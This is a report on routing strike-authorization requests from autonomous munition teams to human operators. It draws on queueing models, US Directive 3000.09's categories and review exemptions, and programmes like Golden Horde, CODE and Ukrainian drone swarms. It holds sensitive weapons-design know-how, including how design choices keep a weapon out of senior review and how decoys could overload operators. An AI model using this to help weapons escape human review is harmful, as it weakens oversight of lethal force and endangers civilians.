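So far μ has been constant. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, let it depend on how busy the operator has been. They describe this with a number x between 0 and 1, which changes over time as follows:

dx/dt = (b − x)/τ

Here b is 1 while the operator is working and 0 otherwise, and τ (tau) sets how long past work continues to matter. The model draws on the Yerkes-Dodson law from psychology, which holds that performance improves with mental arousal up to a point and then declines.

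Savla and Frazzoli, in *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators*, illustrate this with a U-shaped curve from one of their earlier experiments. The service time for an average task is 229x² − 267x + 99 seconds, which is 99 seconds for an operator who has been idle for a long time (x = 0), 61 seconds for one who never gets a break (x = 1), and 21 seconds at best in between.

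Their remedy is to hold the next task until x falls to a threshold. They proved that when tasks are identical and arrive at regular intervals, no other release rule can handle a higher arrival rate. With their curve and a τ of five minutes, the best threshold is about 0.65. The operator then spends about 22 seconds on each task and rests for 11, completing 1.8 tasks a minute, compared with just under one when working without a pause.

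The pauses also keep a temporary burst of tasks from causing a lasting backlog. At 1.2 tasks a minute, this operator can settle into being busy a little under half the time. But if a burst pushes x above about 0.91, the operator slows down and has even less time to rest, so the backlog keeps growing. In a munition team, that backlog would appear as lapses that continue after the burst ends.

One surprising result is that an operator can handle more work if tasks vary in length than if they are all of average length, because the rest needed after a task grows more slowly than the task's length.

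The evidence for applying this to people is limited. Savla and Frazzoli call the experimental basis for the curve a loose justification, and describe the evidence in *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators* (2012) as preliminary. Tasks also did not lapse in their original model, so holding one back carried no penalty as long as the operator eventually caught up. With strike requests, a launcher might drive away during the 11-second rest. A commander may also find it hard to accept an operator sitting idle while requests wait.

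### Why speed is the wrong goal

Savla and Frazzoli's policy is designed for throughput, the number of tasks an operator completes in a given time. A serious objection to this goal for strike requests is that it rewards quick approval. The lapse formula has the same problem. At one request a minute, cutting the decision time from 30 seconds to 15 reduces lapses from 12% to 3%, and an operator who approved every request without reading it would have almost none.

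Savla and Frazzoli left accuracy to future work, but a designer can add it to the calculation. Suppose an operator is right 95% of the time with an average of 30 seconds per request, but only 80% of the time with an average of 15. These accuracies are invented, but the lapses are calculated from the formula.

| Requests per minute | Mean decision time | Right answers | Wrong answers | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
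| 1 | 30 seconds | 84% | 4% | 12% |
| 1 | 15 seconds | 77% | 19% | 3% |
| 4 | 30 seconds | 46% | 2% | 51% |
| 4 | 15 seconds | 64% | 16% | 20% |

Rushing produces more wrong answers whether requests arrive at one a minute or four a minute. It also produces fewer right answers at the lower rate, but more at the higher rate. At four requests a minute, the operator should take the full 30 seconds and let half the requests lapse if a wrong answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

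### Skipping some requests to judge others properly

Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010), in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, worked out how long an operator should spend on each task. In their model, the chance of a correct decision follows an S-shaped curve: it stays low at first, rises steeply, then levels off. In one example, the chance after t seconds is:

f(t) = 1/(1 + e^(5 − t))

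If ten tasks are waiting and the operator has 30 seconds in all, spending three seconds on each gives a 12% chance of deciding each one correctly, or about 1.2 correct decisions on average. The best plan is to drop six tasks and spend 7.5 seconds on each of the other four, which gives an average of 3.7 correct decisions.

The researchers then let the operator take as long as necessary, but applied a penalty for every second that each task waited. With ten tasks and a penalty of 0.02 per second, the best policy is to skip four, spend about 6.8 seconds on the next, and take gradually longer as the list shrinks, up to 8.9 seconds for the last. As the penalty rises, the best time for a task falls to a critical value and then drops to zero. The operator should therefore spend at least that critical time on a task or skip it.

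If the accuracy curve rose quickly from the start and then more and more slowly, it would be best to divide a fixed amount of time equally among the tasks.

Srivastava and colleagues gave one point for a correct decision and no penalty for a wrong one. Their curve also covers only cases in which the object the operator is looking for is present, so an operator who always said yes would always be right. Neither choice is suitable for strikes. If a wrong answer loses four points, the best plan in the 30-second example changes to dropping seven tasks and spending ten seconds on each of the other three.

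A later version of the model, in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013), deals with the one-sided curve by averaging the operator's accuracy over cases with and without an anomaly. It also gives more weight to tasks from important regions. The software recommends a time for each task, and allows for mistakes by combining several of the operator's decisions before it reports an anomaly. The model represents deadlines only as a penalty for waiting, so a late answer still has some value, as in the Electric Elves model.

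*Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) combines the two lines of research. In its model, the operator's speed depends on their mental state, the software recommends how carefully to judge each task, and the operator can skip tasks to keep the queue from growing.

These models treat tasks as interchangeable or rank them by weights that someone has chosen. Software that recommends which strike requests to skip influences which targets no one reviews, and it should record the skipped requests as lapsed, not refused.

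Designers can also impose a minimum decision time, whatever the law requires. If it raised the average decision time from 30 seconds to 60, then by the lapse formula, lapses at one request a minute would rise from 12% to 31%. A timer can stop an operator from answering too soon, but it can't ensure that the operator studies the image.

### Munitions that decide whether to ask

Another way to shorten the list is for munitions to send fewer requests when the operator is busy. Queueing theorists call it "balking" when a customer sees a line and decides not to join. The economist Pinhas Naor analysed this in 1969. In his model, a customer joins if n others are already there and:

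R − nC/μ ≥ 0

R is the reward for being served and C is the loss per minute of waiting. In an invented example, a munition loses search time worth a quarter of a target for each minute it circles, and the operator takes 30 seconds per request. If a request has a 75% chance of being for a real target, R is 0.75 and the munition should join a list of up to six. If the chance is 25%, it should join a list of no more than two.

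Raeissi and Farinelli (2018), in *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, had robots learn by trial and error when to join the queue for an operator. They simulated five boats monitoring water quality at 30 locations, with one operator. A boat with a problem could wait for the operator or carry on alone and risk a failure. The risk was 90% for a low battery, 40% for crossing a dangerous area and 20% for losing its connection. A failure took the operator longer to fix than the original problem.

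The researchers trained the boats on more than 4,000 simulated missions, then tested them on 30 missions. The best method reduced the team's idle time by up to 68% compared with first come, first served, in which every boat always joined the queue. With this method, each boat knew only its own situation and the length of the queue. Boats that couldn't see the queue did much worse, and a single program that tracked the state of every boat learned more slowly and performed less well. This is encouraging for munitions with a weak data link, because the queue's length can be sent in a very short message.

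However, much of the benefit came from letting the boats act alone, which Raeissi and Farinelli could do because failures only wasted time. A munition that balked could only take another look, wait until the list was shorter, or give up on the target and continue searching.

Training would also need a different reward. The boats learned to reduce the time they spent idle, and munitions trained in the same way might learn not to ask about targets that take an operator a long time to judge. A designer would have to penalize abandoning a real target, and would need simulated targets with known identities to do it. The boats adjusted when the operator's speed changed during training, but munitions trained with a fast operator might send too many requests to a slow one.

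## What Directive 3000.09 requires and what it implies for routing requests

A munition that doesn't send a request can't strike, because its designers have made an operator's approval a condition of attacking. US policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, doesn't impose that condition on every weapon. The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no rules about lists of requests or unanswered requests. But its definitions determine how much a designer can leave to software before a weapon moves into a more heavily regulated category.

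### Human judgment without approval of every strike

The central rule of Directive 3000.09 is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". News reports have often taken this rule to mean that a person must control the weapon directly, or that the United States bans weapons that choose their own targets.

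The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) corrects both mistakes. US policy doesn't prohibit such weapons, and the judgment it requires concerns broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use them. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A US government paper from 2018 explains that the appropriate level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon.

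An operator can exercise judgment by approving a strike on one vehicle, and a commander can exercise it before launch by choosing an area, a type of target and a time limit. The directive allows both, but it puts the weapons in different categories.

One provision comes close to a rule about routing. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. A munition team whose approved strike is running late must therefore drop the strike or send a new request.

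The directive also requires that the interface be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The interface should also make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. The directive does not apply to unarmed aircraft, so it would not have covered COUNTER's reconnaissance drones.

### Where the definitions draw the line

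A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Software in a semi-autonomous weapon can find and identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition in, but the operator must keep control of the decision to select targets.

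An authorization request fits this scheme well. When the software classifies a vehicle as a launcher, the vehicle becomes a potential target, and the operator selects it by approving the request. The software can then choose the munition, the route and the moment of attack. The team stays semi-autonomous as long as the munition attacks only that vehicle.

Scerri and colleagues' mobile software agents could carry a strike decision around a team, but because the directive defines an operator as a person, the weapon would be autonomous if one of the agents made the decision.

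The table applies the definitions to several possible designs. The classifications are inferences from the text.

| Design | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions strike one vehicle after an operator approves it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Munitions strike a convoy that an operator has approved as a group | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Munitions strike any launcher they find in an area an operator has marked | Autonomous | Yes |
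| Munitions strike unless an operator vetoes it within 30 seconds | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, except for some defensive uses |
| Munitions strike if no operator answers in time | Autonomous | Yes |
| Munitions request approval but also have a mode for striking without it | Both | Yes |

The two definitions overlap because "can" describes a weapon's capability and "intended" describes its purpose. A munition that could strike alone, but whose users approve every strike, seems to meet both. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), from the law and security site Just Security, gives Anduril's Altius drones as an example. They can carry out an entire mission alone, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to engage.

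The directive partly settles this by counting a weapon as purely semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which its designers or users intend it to work autonomously. A weapon whose designers have disabled its autonomous capability might pass that test, but one with a setting labelled "no operator available" would not.

Commanders in the field can't change a weapon's category on their own. They must use each weapon as the Pentagon approved it, and they need specific approval before they modify a semi-autonomous weapon to strike without an operator's permission. A unit with a backlog of requests therefore couldn't clear it by switching on automatic approval.

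### Senior review and its exemptions

Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. Among other things, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps to limits of time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets.

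Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, by striking equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that strike equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles on deployment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

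A munition team that hunts missile launchers could normally use only the first exemption. Its developers can therefore avoid two rounds of senior review by requiring approval for each target, though ordinary testing and legal review still apply.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser than the one for bases. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) notes that it isn't limited to local defence against urgent or massed attacks. A developer might argue that munitions hunting air defence radars are defending the drones that will fly in behind them. That would stretch the meaning of "defending" a long way, but the directive doesn't clearly rule it out.

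The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when this happens.

Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, and he describes the phrase about human judgment as unchanged. Several other changes matter for munition teams:

- The 2012 text limited only the duration of an engagement. The 2023 text adds limits on area and other conditions, so the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.
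- Relevant personnel must be able to understand, audit and explain the technology and its data sources.
- An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.
- Testing must "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as intended, whereas the older text used the stronger word "ensure".

Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, called it "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change, which was one reason it considered the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. The two sides largely agree about what the text does, but not about whether the 2012 policy was good enough.

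### One approval for several targets

Sycara and Lewis's distinction between O(1) and O(n) commands suggested that an operator could approve every launcher in a marked area with a single action. The directive requires a "specific target group" to be discrete, such as a particular formation of tanks. Neither a general class of targets nor a particular model of tank qualifies. An operator who approves every launcher in an area has approved a class, so the team is autonomous under the directive.

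Just Security treats the exclusion of very broad categories as something that the directive's examples "could suggest". In fact the definition states it outright.

Approving a group can still save a lot of time. Suppose five launchers are travelling in a convoy and the operator can see all of them in one image. Judging five separate requests at 45 seconds each would take three minutes and 45 seconds. If the operator could judge the whole convoy in 90 seconds, the last answer would come more than two minutes sooner. The operator would still have to look at each vehicle, because a convoy can include civilian vehicles, such as a bus.

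Approval to strike a group is harder to apply once the group breaks up. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm to strike a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may search for them one by one, and whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

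If the tanks scattered at 30 kilometres an hour just after the sighting, they could be anywhere within ten kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. That is nearly three times what one LOCAAS could search in a flight. A swarm searching so large an area for tanks is looking for a type of vehicle, whatever the operator originally approved.

The answer would be different if the drones had kept each tank in view since the approval, because they could then match each tank to one the operator had seen. Continuous tracking therefore seems a better test than distance or elapsed time, although the directive doesn't include it. A request for a group could list each vehicle and its track. If the team lost sight of one vehicle, only the approval for that vehicle would end.

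### Consequences for the design of requests

The directive leaves the details of routing to designers. The consequences that follow are inferences from its text, and some are firmer than others.

Silence can never count as approval if the team is to remain semi-autonomous. A time-out that ends in a strike lets the weapon engage a target no operator has selected. The Electric Elves strategy of asking a person and then letting the agent decide if no answer comes would therefore put a munition in the autonomous category, even if requests almost never timed out. So would a veto design, in which the munition strikes unless an operator objects. The directive wouldn't forbid either design, but both would normally need senior review.

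The request must also include enough evidence for the operator to judge it. The directive regulates interfaces so that operators make "informed and appropriate decisions", and a label reading "launcher, 90%" gives them little basis for one. A recent image, its age and a view of the surroundings are probably the minimum. Since the interface should also show what the system will do, the request should explain what will happen after approval. In Carretta and colleagues' trial, a joint attack by 16 munitions took about two and a half minutes to finish after the operator authorized it. An operator who expects an immediate strike might answer differently from one who knows about that delay.

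The rule on ending an engagement or getting further input implies fairly directly that a material change should reopen the decision, though the directive doesn't define a material change. A change could reasonably count as material if the team has lost track of the vehicle, people have appeared near it, or the strike will come later than the time given in the request. Replacing one munition with an identical one probably isn't material.

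Four minutes after a munition loses track of a launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of nearly 13 square kilometres. On the worst battlefield in Dunkel's simulation, a munition searching all of that area would have about a 22% chance of coming across at least one false target that it would attack. After two minutes the chance would be 6%, because the area grows with the square of the time. If the munition struck the wrong vehicle, it would have attacked something the operator had not approved.

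Reopening decisions too readily would also cause more requests to lapse. In the earlier queueing example with one request a minute, 12% of requests lapsed. If half of all requests came back once for a second judgment, the operator would face one and a half requests a minute and about 18% would lapse. The software should therefore update the request for minor changes without sending it back to the operator.

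The directive probably allows software to rank requests, though this case is less clear. It allows software to prioritize "selected targets", meaning those an operator has already chosen, and ranking requests comes before that choice. But the directive's list of permitted functions is only a set of examples, and one of them is bringing potential targets to an operator's attention.

With four requests a minute and one operator, about half the requests lapse, so the ranking largely determines which half the operator sees. This ranking isn't selection in the directive's sense, because nobody strikes the targets at the bottom and the operator can refuse those at the top. It becomes selection in effect when the operator approves whatever comes first. Automation bias makes this more likely, which is another reason to mix in test requests. To check the ranking, the software could pick one request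 in ten at random from the whole list, which would show how many real targets it was ranking too low for the operator to see.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and argues that software which selects targets and commands munitions should itself count as a weapon system. Its proposed definition covers software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so ranking software that waits for an operator wouldn't meet it. But CSIS also wants the directive to cover any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might well include ranking software. Whether the directive covers the software itself would matter most when the software commands weapons from several manufacturers, since a test of one munition might not cover it.

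The directive sets no limit on an operator's workload, so a cap on requests is one of the weaker inferences. The argument for a cap is that an operator with too many requests may not have time to find a reason to refuse a strike, even with the authority to refuse it. At 45 seconds a request, the 70% utilization limit allows 28 requests in half an hour. On Dunkel's worst battlefield, 28 requests are enough for about nine munitions, or 21 if two independent looks must agree before each request.

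Even if the lapses caused by overload harm no civilians, the cap would also protect the quality of the answers the operator does give. Nor is inaction a complete solution under the directive. According to its definition of failure, reducing the risk of unintended strikes doesn't mean "never engaging targets".

An enemy could also overload the operator on purpose. The directive requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and it lists decoys and human error among the possible causes of failure. In the queueing example, decoys that raised the flow from one request a minute to four would make about half of all requests lapse, so many real launchers would escape even if there were no false strikes. Testing the recognition software alone might not reveal this weakness, because it arises from the combination of software and operator.

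Finally, the team should record each decision. The directive requires technology that personnel can audit, and its ethical principles call for traceable methods, but it doesn't explicitly require a log of every answer. A useful log would include the image the operator saw, who held the request at each moment, how long it was open and whether it ended in approval, refusal or a lapse. Investigators could then tell whether an operator who mistakenly approved a strike had spent 40 seconds on the request or only two seconds.

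### Judgment exercised before launch

All these consequences assume that someone judges each target during the mission. On the opposing reading, a commander has already exercised enough judgment by choosing the area, the type of target and the rules for attacking it, so a munition could strike without sending a request. The original LOCAAS would fit this reading, since it searched for certain types of target and had fuel for only half an hour.

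The directive's text suggests that a person need not approve every strike. It includes a review process for autonomous weapons, which would make little sense if every strike required approval. The Congressional Research Service also describes human judgment as covering where and why to use a weapon, and commanders can settle both before launch.

There are also practical arguments against requiring an operator to approve every strike. Jamming can cut the link to the operator, and every request then lapses. A commander who spends an hour studying an area may also exercise more judgment than an operator who has 45 seconds to assess a blurred image while five more requests wait. Approving every strike can become a routine that adds delay but little thought.

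The value of approving each strike depends largely on what the commander can know about the area in advance. In Dunkel's runs without cooperation, the munitions made more than twice as many false attacks as kills on the worst battlefield, and approving each strike could have prevented most of those mistakes. On a battlefield with no false targets, they made no false attacks, so there were no mistakes for approval to prevent.

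So the opposing reading is reasonable for empty desert but much less so for a road between villages. Even in the desert, it holds only if nobody has moved in since the last reconnaissance. A commander who decides before launch that launchers are legitimate targets can't know whether a bus will be parked beside one 20 minutes later.

A team could combine the two approaches by striking without permission in some areas and sending requests in others. It would then need senior review because it would have an autonomous mode. The directive permits both designs, so the disagreement is often about whether a weapon's developers should have to go through that review.

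### An overdue revision

The directive is Pentagon policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war, as the administration now calls the defence secretary, 90 days to issue an update, and it requires a review every year. CSIS dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which puts the deadline at 3 September.

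Searches of public sources up to 4 December 2026 found no published revision of the directive, but an unpublished one could exist. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without public disclosure. If the department has changed the directive, the law requires it to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days and explain why. Until a new version appears, the 2023 text is the best public guide.

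The memorandum gives few clues about what the update will contain. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command" and are controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system that gives its operator a veto could meet that standard, so the standard doesn't require approval before each strike. The phrase "human judgment" doesn't appear in the memorandum. Its section on accountability covers free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, but not who is responsible for a mistaken strike.

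Outside proposals differ on what most needs fixing. Just Security's proposal would have the Pentagon define more precisely how tightly bounded a target group must be and clarify where AI systems that plan operations fit in. CSIS's would expand the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that directs it.

The boundary of a target group probably matters more for routing. If the Pentagon decided that a scattered formation was no longer a group, each tank might need its own request, and the operator would have more requests to review just as the targets were getting away. A looser rule would reduce the number of requests by letting software decide which tanks belonged to the original formation. That would shift some of the target selection from the operator to the software without changing the weapon's official category.

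Congress is working mainly on how to organize autonomous forces. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence authorization bill for 2027 would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget line and authority to run operational tests. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reported in October that the provision appeared only in the Senate's version and that the final bill might not include it.

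The Pentagon is preparing a similar command in the meantime. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that calls for initial operations by 1 October 2027. Officials have until the end of December to discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

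## Golden Horde, CODE and wartime drone teams: where the human decision sits

Weapon developers have tried placing the human decision at two points, before launch and during flight. In Golden Horde, a US Air Force programme that linked guided bombs by radio, mission planners made the decision before launch. In Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, a supervisor made it by answering recommendations from aircraft in flight. Ukrainian units seem to use both approaches in combat.

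The table compares Golden Horde and CODE with two systems in use in Ukraine, Swarmer and Pasika.

| System | What a person approves | When | Size of team | Requests in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Horde | Targets or target groups, and the rules for attacking them | Mission planning | Up to six bombs in tests | No |
| CODE | Actions that the team recommends | In flight, while the link works | Up to 30 aircraft under one commander in tests, 24 of them simulated | Yes |
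| Swarmer | One target, or a zone to search and an order to attack | Accounts differ | Usually three drones, with a crew of three | Accounts differ |
| Pasika | Targets that the operator has identified | In flight | Not published | No, the drones wait for orders |

### Bombs with a playbook

Golden Horde modified the Small Diameter Bomb, a glide bomb already in service, so that bombs dropped together could share what their seekers detected. AFRL's fact sheet *Golden Horde Colosseum* calls the weapons semi-autonomous because they attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator selected during mission planning. Before launch, the bombs also receive rules that set out acceptable options and what to do if they find none.

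The bombs coordinate through "plays", which are predefined team behaviours that certain conditions switch on or off. The playbook is loaded into the bombs before the mission, and according to Janes they can select only from the plays in it. The planners therefore approve both the target and every play the team might use, without knowing which ones it will use.

In the first flight test, in December 2020, an F-16 released two bombs whose seekers detected a GPS jammer. Following their rules, the bombs selected two higher-priority targets instead of the jammer. Airforce Technology reports that they hit a failsafe location rather than those targets because a faulty software load kept the navigation system from receiving the new guidance commands.

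A glide bomb can't circle while it waits for an answer. If it requested permission to strike and nobody replied, it would still come down somewhere, so whoever picks the failsafe location is also deciding who might get hurt.

In the second test, four bombs identified a "pop-up" target and followed their preset rules without human intervention, according to AFCEA's *Networked Munitions Take Flight*. A pop-up target appears during the mission, which seems inconsistent with an operator having selected every target beforehand, unless the planners had chosen that particular object and didn't know when it would appear. If they had listed only its type, they had approved a class of targets.

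The last test, in May 2021, used six bombs. AFRL (2021) reports that a ground station sent them an order during flight to engage a new high-priority target. Such an order travels in the opposite direction to an authorization request. Nobody has to answer a request from the bombs, but somebody outside the team has to notice the new target and get a message to them. The test completed the work on the bombs, and the programme moved on to simulation and surrogate aircraft.

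A later Air Force contract would have given munitions more freedom. *Autonomous Swarming AI Munitions for USAF* (Rees, 2022) describes a plan for munitions to vote on the best play and switch to another in flight. The contractor's chief executive spoke of algorithms with "dialable" human influence, which leaves commanders to decide the minimum level allowed.

### Recommendations from the air

DARPA's *CODE* describes aircraft that continuously assess their situation and recommend team actions, which one supervisor approves or disapproves. In an earlier description by DARPA (2015), the supervisor could also tell the team to collect more data.

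A recommendation can bundle several decisions, such as which radar to attack, which two aircraft should go and which should watch. The supervisor then gives one answer instead of three, but has more to check and may object to only one part of the plan. Asking for more data helps when an image is unclear, but the same question returns later and lengthens the list of requests.

DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports on three weeks of tests in Arizona, with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. A mission commander supervised the aircraft at first, but could give in-flight approval only while the communications link worked. When it failed, the aircraft continued without live human direction, following objectives the commander had given them earlier, and engaged both planned and pop-up targets. How a team should behave after losing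 its link is a separate design question, but in these tests that behavior determined whether a person saw the target at all.

The final demonstration took place in February 2019, with six real aircraft, up to 14 simulated ones and virtual targets. DARPA (2019) planned to hand the software to the Navy that year. Neither account of the tests gives the number of recommendations the supervisor received, the time each answer took or the share of answers that were wrong. The CODE tests therefore provide good evidence that aircraft can coordinate under jamming but very little about an operator's workload.

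The real aircraft also had only about a tenth of the speed and performance of those DARPA had in mind, so DARPA scaled the simulated threats to match. But faster aircraft would probably find targets faster, and the supervisor would still need as long to decide on each one.

### What Ukrainian operators approve

Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine, makes software that lets small drones divide an attack among themselves. A Wall Street Journal report, republished by To Vima as *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, describes a common mission against a trench. An operator assigns one reconnaissance drone and two bombers a zone to search and orders them to engage when they spot an enemy position. The drones decide which of them releases its bombs, and when.

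In that account, the operator approves an area and a kind of target before anyone has seen the target. In The Economist's version, published in The Straits Times as *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, the operator uses the scout drone to find a target, and the bombers then engage it. Swarmer's chief executive, Alex Fink, gave AFP a third version, in which either pilots attack manually or operators select the targets and the drones carry out the attacks (blue News, *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones*, 2026).

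All three accounts may be right about different missions or versions of the software, but only the Journal's seems to describe a strike that can go ahead without a person looking at the particular trench. The company told the Journal that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger, which could mean approving the trench as a target or giving the order to search and attack.

The evidence that units use the software in combat is stronger than the evidence of how much they use it. A Ukrainian officer told the Journal that his unit had used it more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and that others had flown eight. A mission took three people instead of nine, so the usual ratio was still one person per drone. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, put the total at more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. That figure comes from a developer and counts missions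 the software "supported", which may not all have involved several drones attacking together. In May 2026, the director of Ukraine's defence AI centre told AFP that drone swarms were still in the test phase.

With Pasika, made by the Lviv company Sine Engineering, drones fly to an area by themselves and orbit there until the operator tells them to strike targets that the operator has identified. The drones wait for the operator, so no list of requests builds up. The operator's speed in finding targets limits the pace of strikes, and a drone that circles for too long runs down its battery.

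Ukrainian units also use group control for cargo. The operator marks an area, the drones fly there one after another, and the operator switches between them, taking manual control only in the final minutes, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026). The ministry credits the method with doubling one battalion's deliveries within a month. Staggered take-offs can keep two drones from needing the operator at once. This is harder to arrange with search munitions, because no one knows in advance when they will find something.

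*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports a claim by the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that, in a mid-2024 test near Chasiv Yar, ten drones cut their communications link, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without a human deciding on the final attack. The claim is unconfirmed, including by Kyiv, whose official position is that it fields no system that can select and engage targets without human involvement.

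### American software for one operator

American demonstrations have so far put small numbers of drones under one person's command. A defence official told DefenseScoop (2026) that a single operator at Camp Blanding in Florida had commanded three armed drones of different types, which struck their targets almost simultaneously. In *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*, Rozouvan describes an earlier exercise in which an operator spotted four vehicles and designated them as targets, and the drones then attacked on their own. The "hundreds" in the title is the developer's claim about the software's design, while the number demonstrated was at least 20.

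The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is meant to go further by letting one operator direct a mixed fleet across domains such as air and sea. It grew out of a competition worth up to $100 million that began in January 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that the general who then led the effort wanted commanders to state in plain language the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want. Evaluators test whether each entry reduces the operator's workload, and the department plans to publish the results when the competition ends. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the department announced in November that the programme had advanced, and quotes a senior official as saying it "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations".

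The public descriptions mostly cover how an operator gives orders and do not make clear whether the software would request approval for each target. The later phases of the competition include target acquisition and engagement, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. An order with limits and priorities resembles Golden Horde's rules, but it is given in ordinary language, which is easier to misinterpret.

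*OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the plan who said that OpenAI's model, which some of the teams included in their bids, would only translate spoken commands into instructions and would have no targeting authority. But if the model translates "the launchers by the bridge" as every launcher within a kilometre of the bridge, it has changed what the commander approved. The software should probably show its interpretation on a map and wait for confirmation before the drones leave.

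### Old information or a waiting list

If targets are approved before launch, planners can spend an hour on one target without keeping any munition waiting, but the decision rests on older information. Approval in flight uses a current image, but the request may lapse while the operator is busy, or never arrive.

An invented example gives a sense of the scale. Suppose something important changes at each target once an hour on average, such as the vehicle leaving or civilians arriving. If the changes come at random, the chance that nothing has changed after t minutes is e^(−t/60). Suppose also that a munition approved before launch strikes regardless of any change, while an operator who answers in flight always judges correctly, and the strike comes three minutes after the munition took the image. The lapses come from the earlier queueing model, with one operator, 30-second decisions and two-minute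 target windows.

| Approval | Strike, nothing has changed | Strike, something has changed | No strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes before the strike | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| 10 minutes before the strike | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| In flight, one request a minute | 84% | 4% | 12% |
| In flight, four requests a minute | 47% | 2% | 51% |
| In flight, one request a minute, link jammed half the time | 42% | 2% | 56% |

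Approving a strike ten minutes beforehand produces as many good strikes as approving it in flight with a lightly loaded operator, but more than three times as many strikes on a scene that has changed. When the operator receives four requests a minute, in-flight approval loses many good strikes. It would still be better than the earlier approval if the harm from a strike on a changed scene were more than about three times the benefit of a good strike.

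The example overstates the weakness of approval before launch in one respect, because a bomb with a seeker may detect that a radar has gone, though it is less likely to detect that a bus has parked beside the radar. The rate of change also varies greatly between targets. A bridge stays in place for years and a mobile launcher may leave within minutes, so a single policy for both would be wrong for at least one of them.

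### A doctrine for AI that acts first

Bloomberg reviewed the Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, and NDTV carried its account. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning a person initiates actions. The chapter outlines a move to systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

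An authorization request doesn't fit either description very well, because the munition's software makes the request but a person has to approve the strike. "Monitoring" could cover that arrangement, but it sounds more like a veto, and under a veto the strike would go ahead if the operator was too busy to object.

The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and it leaves commanders responsible for following the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

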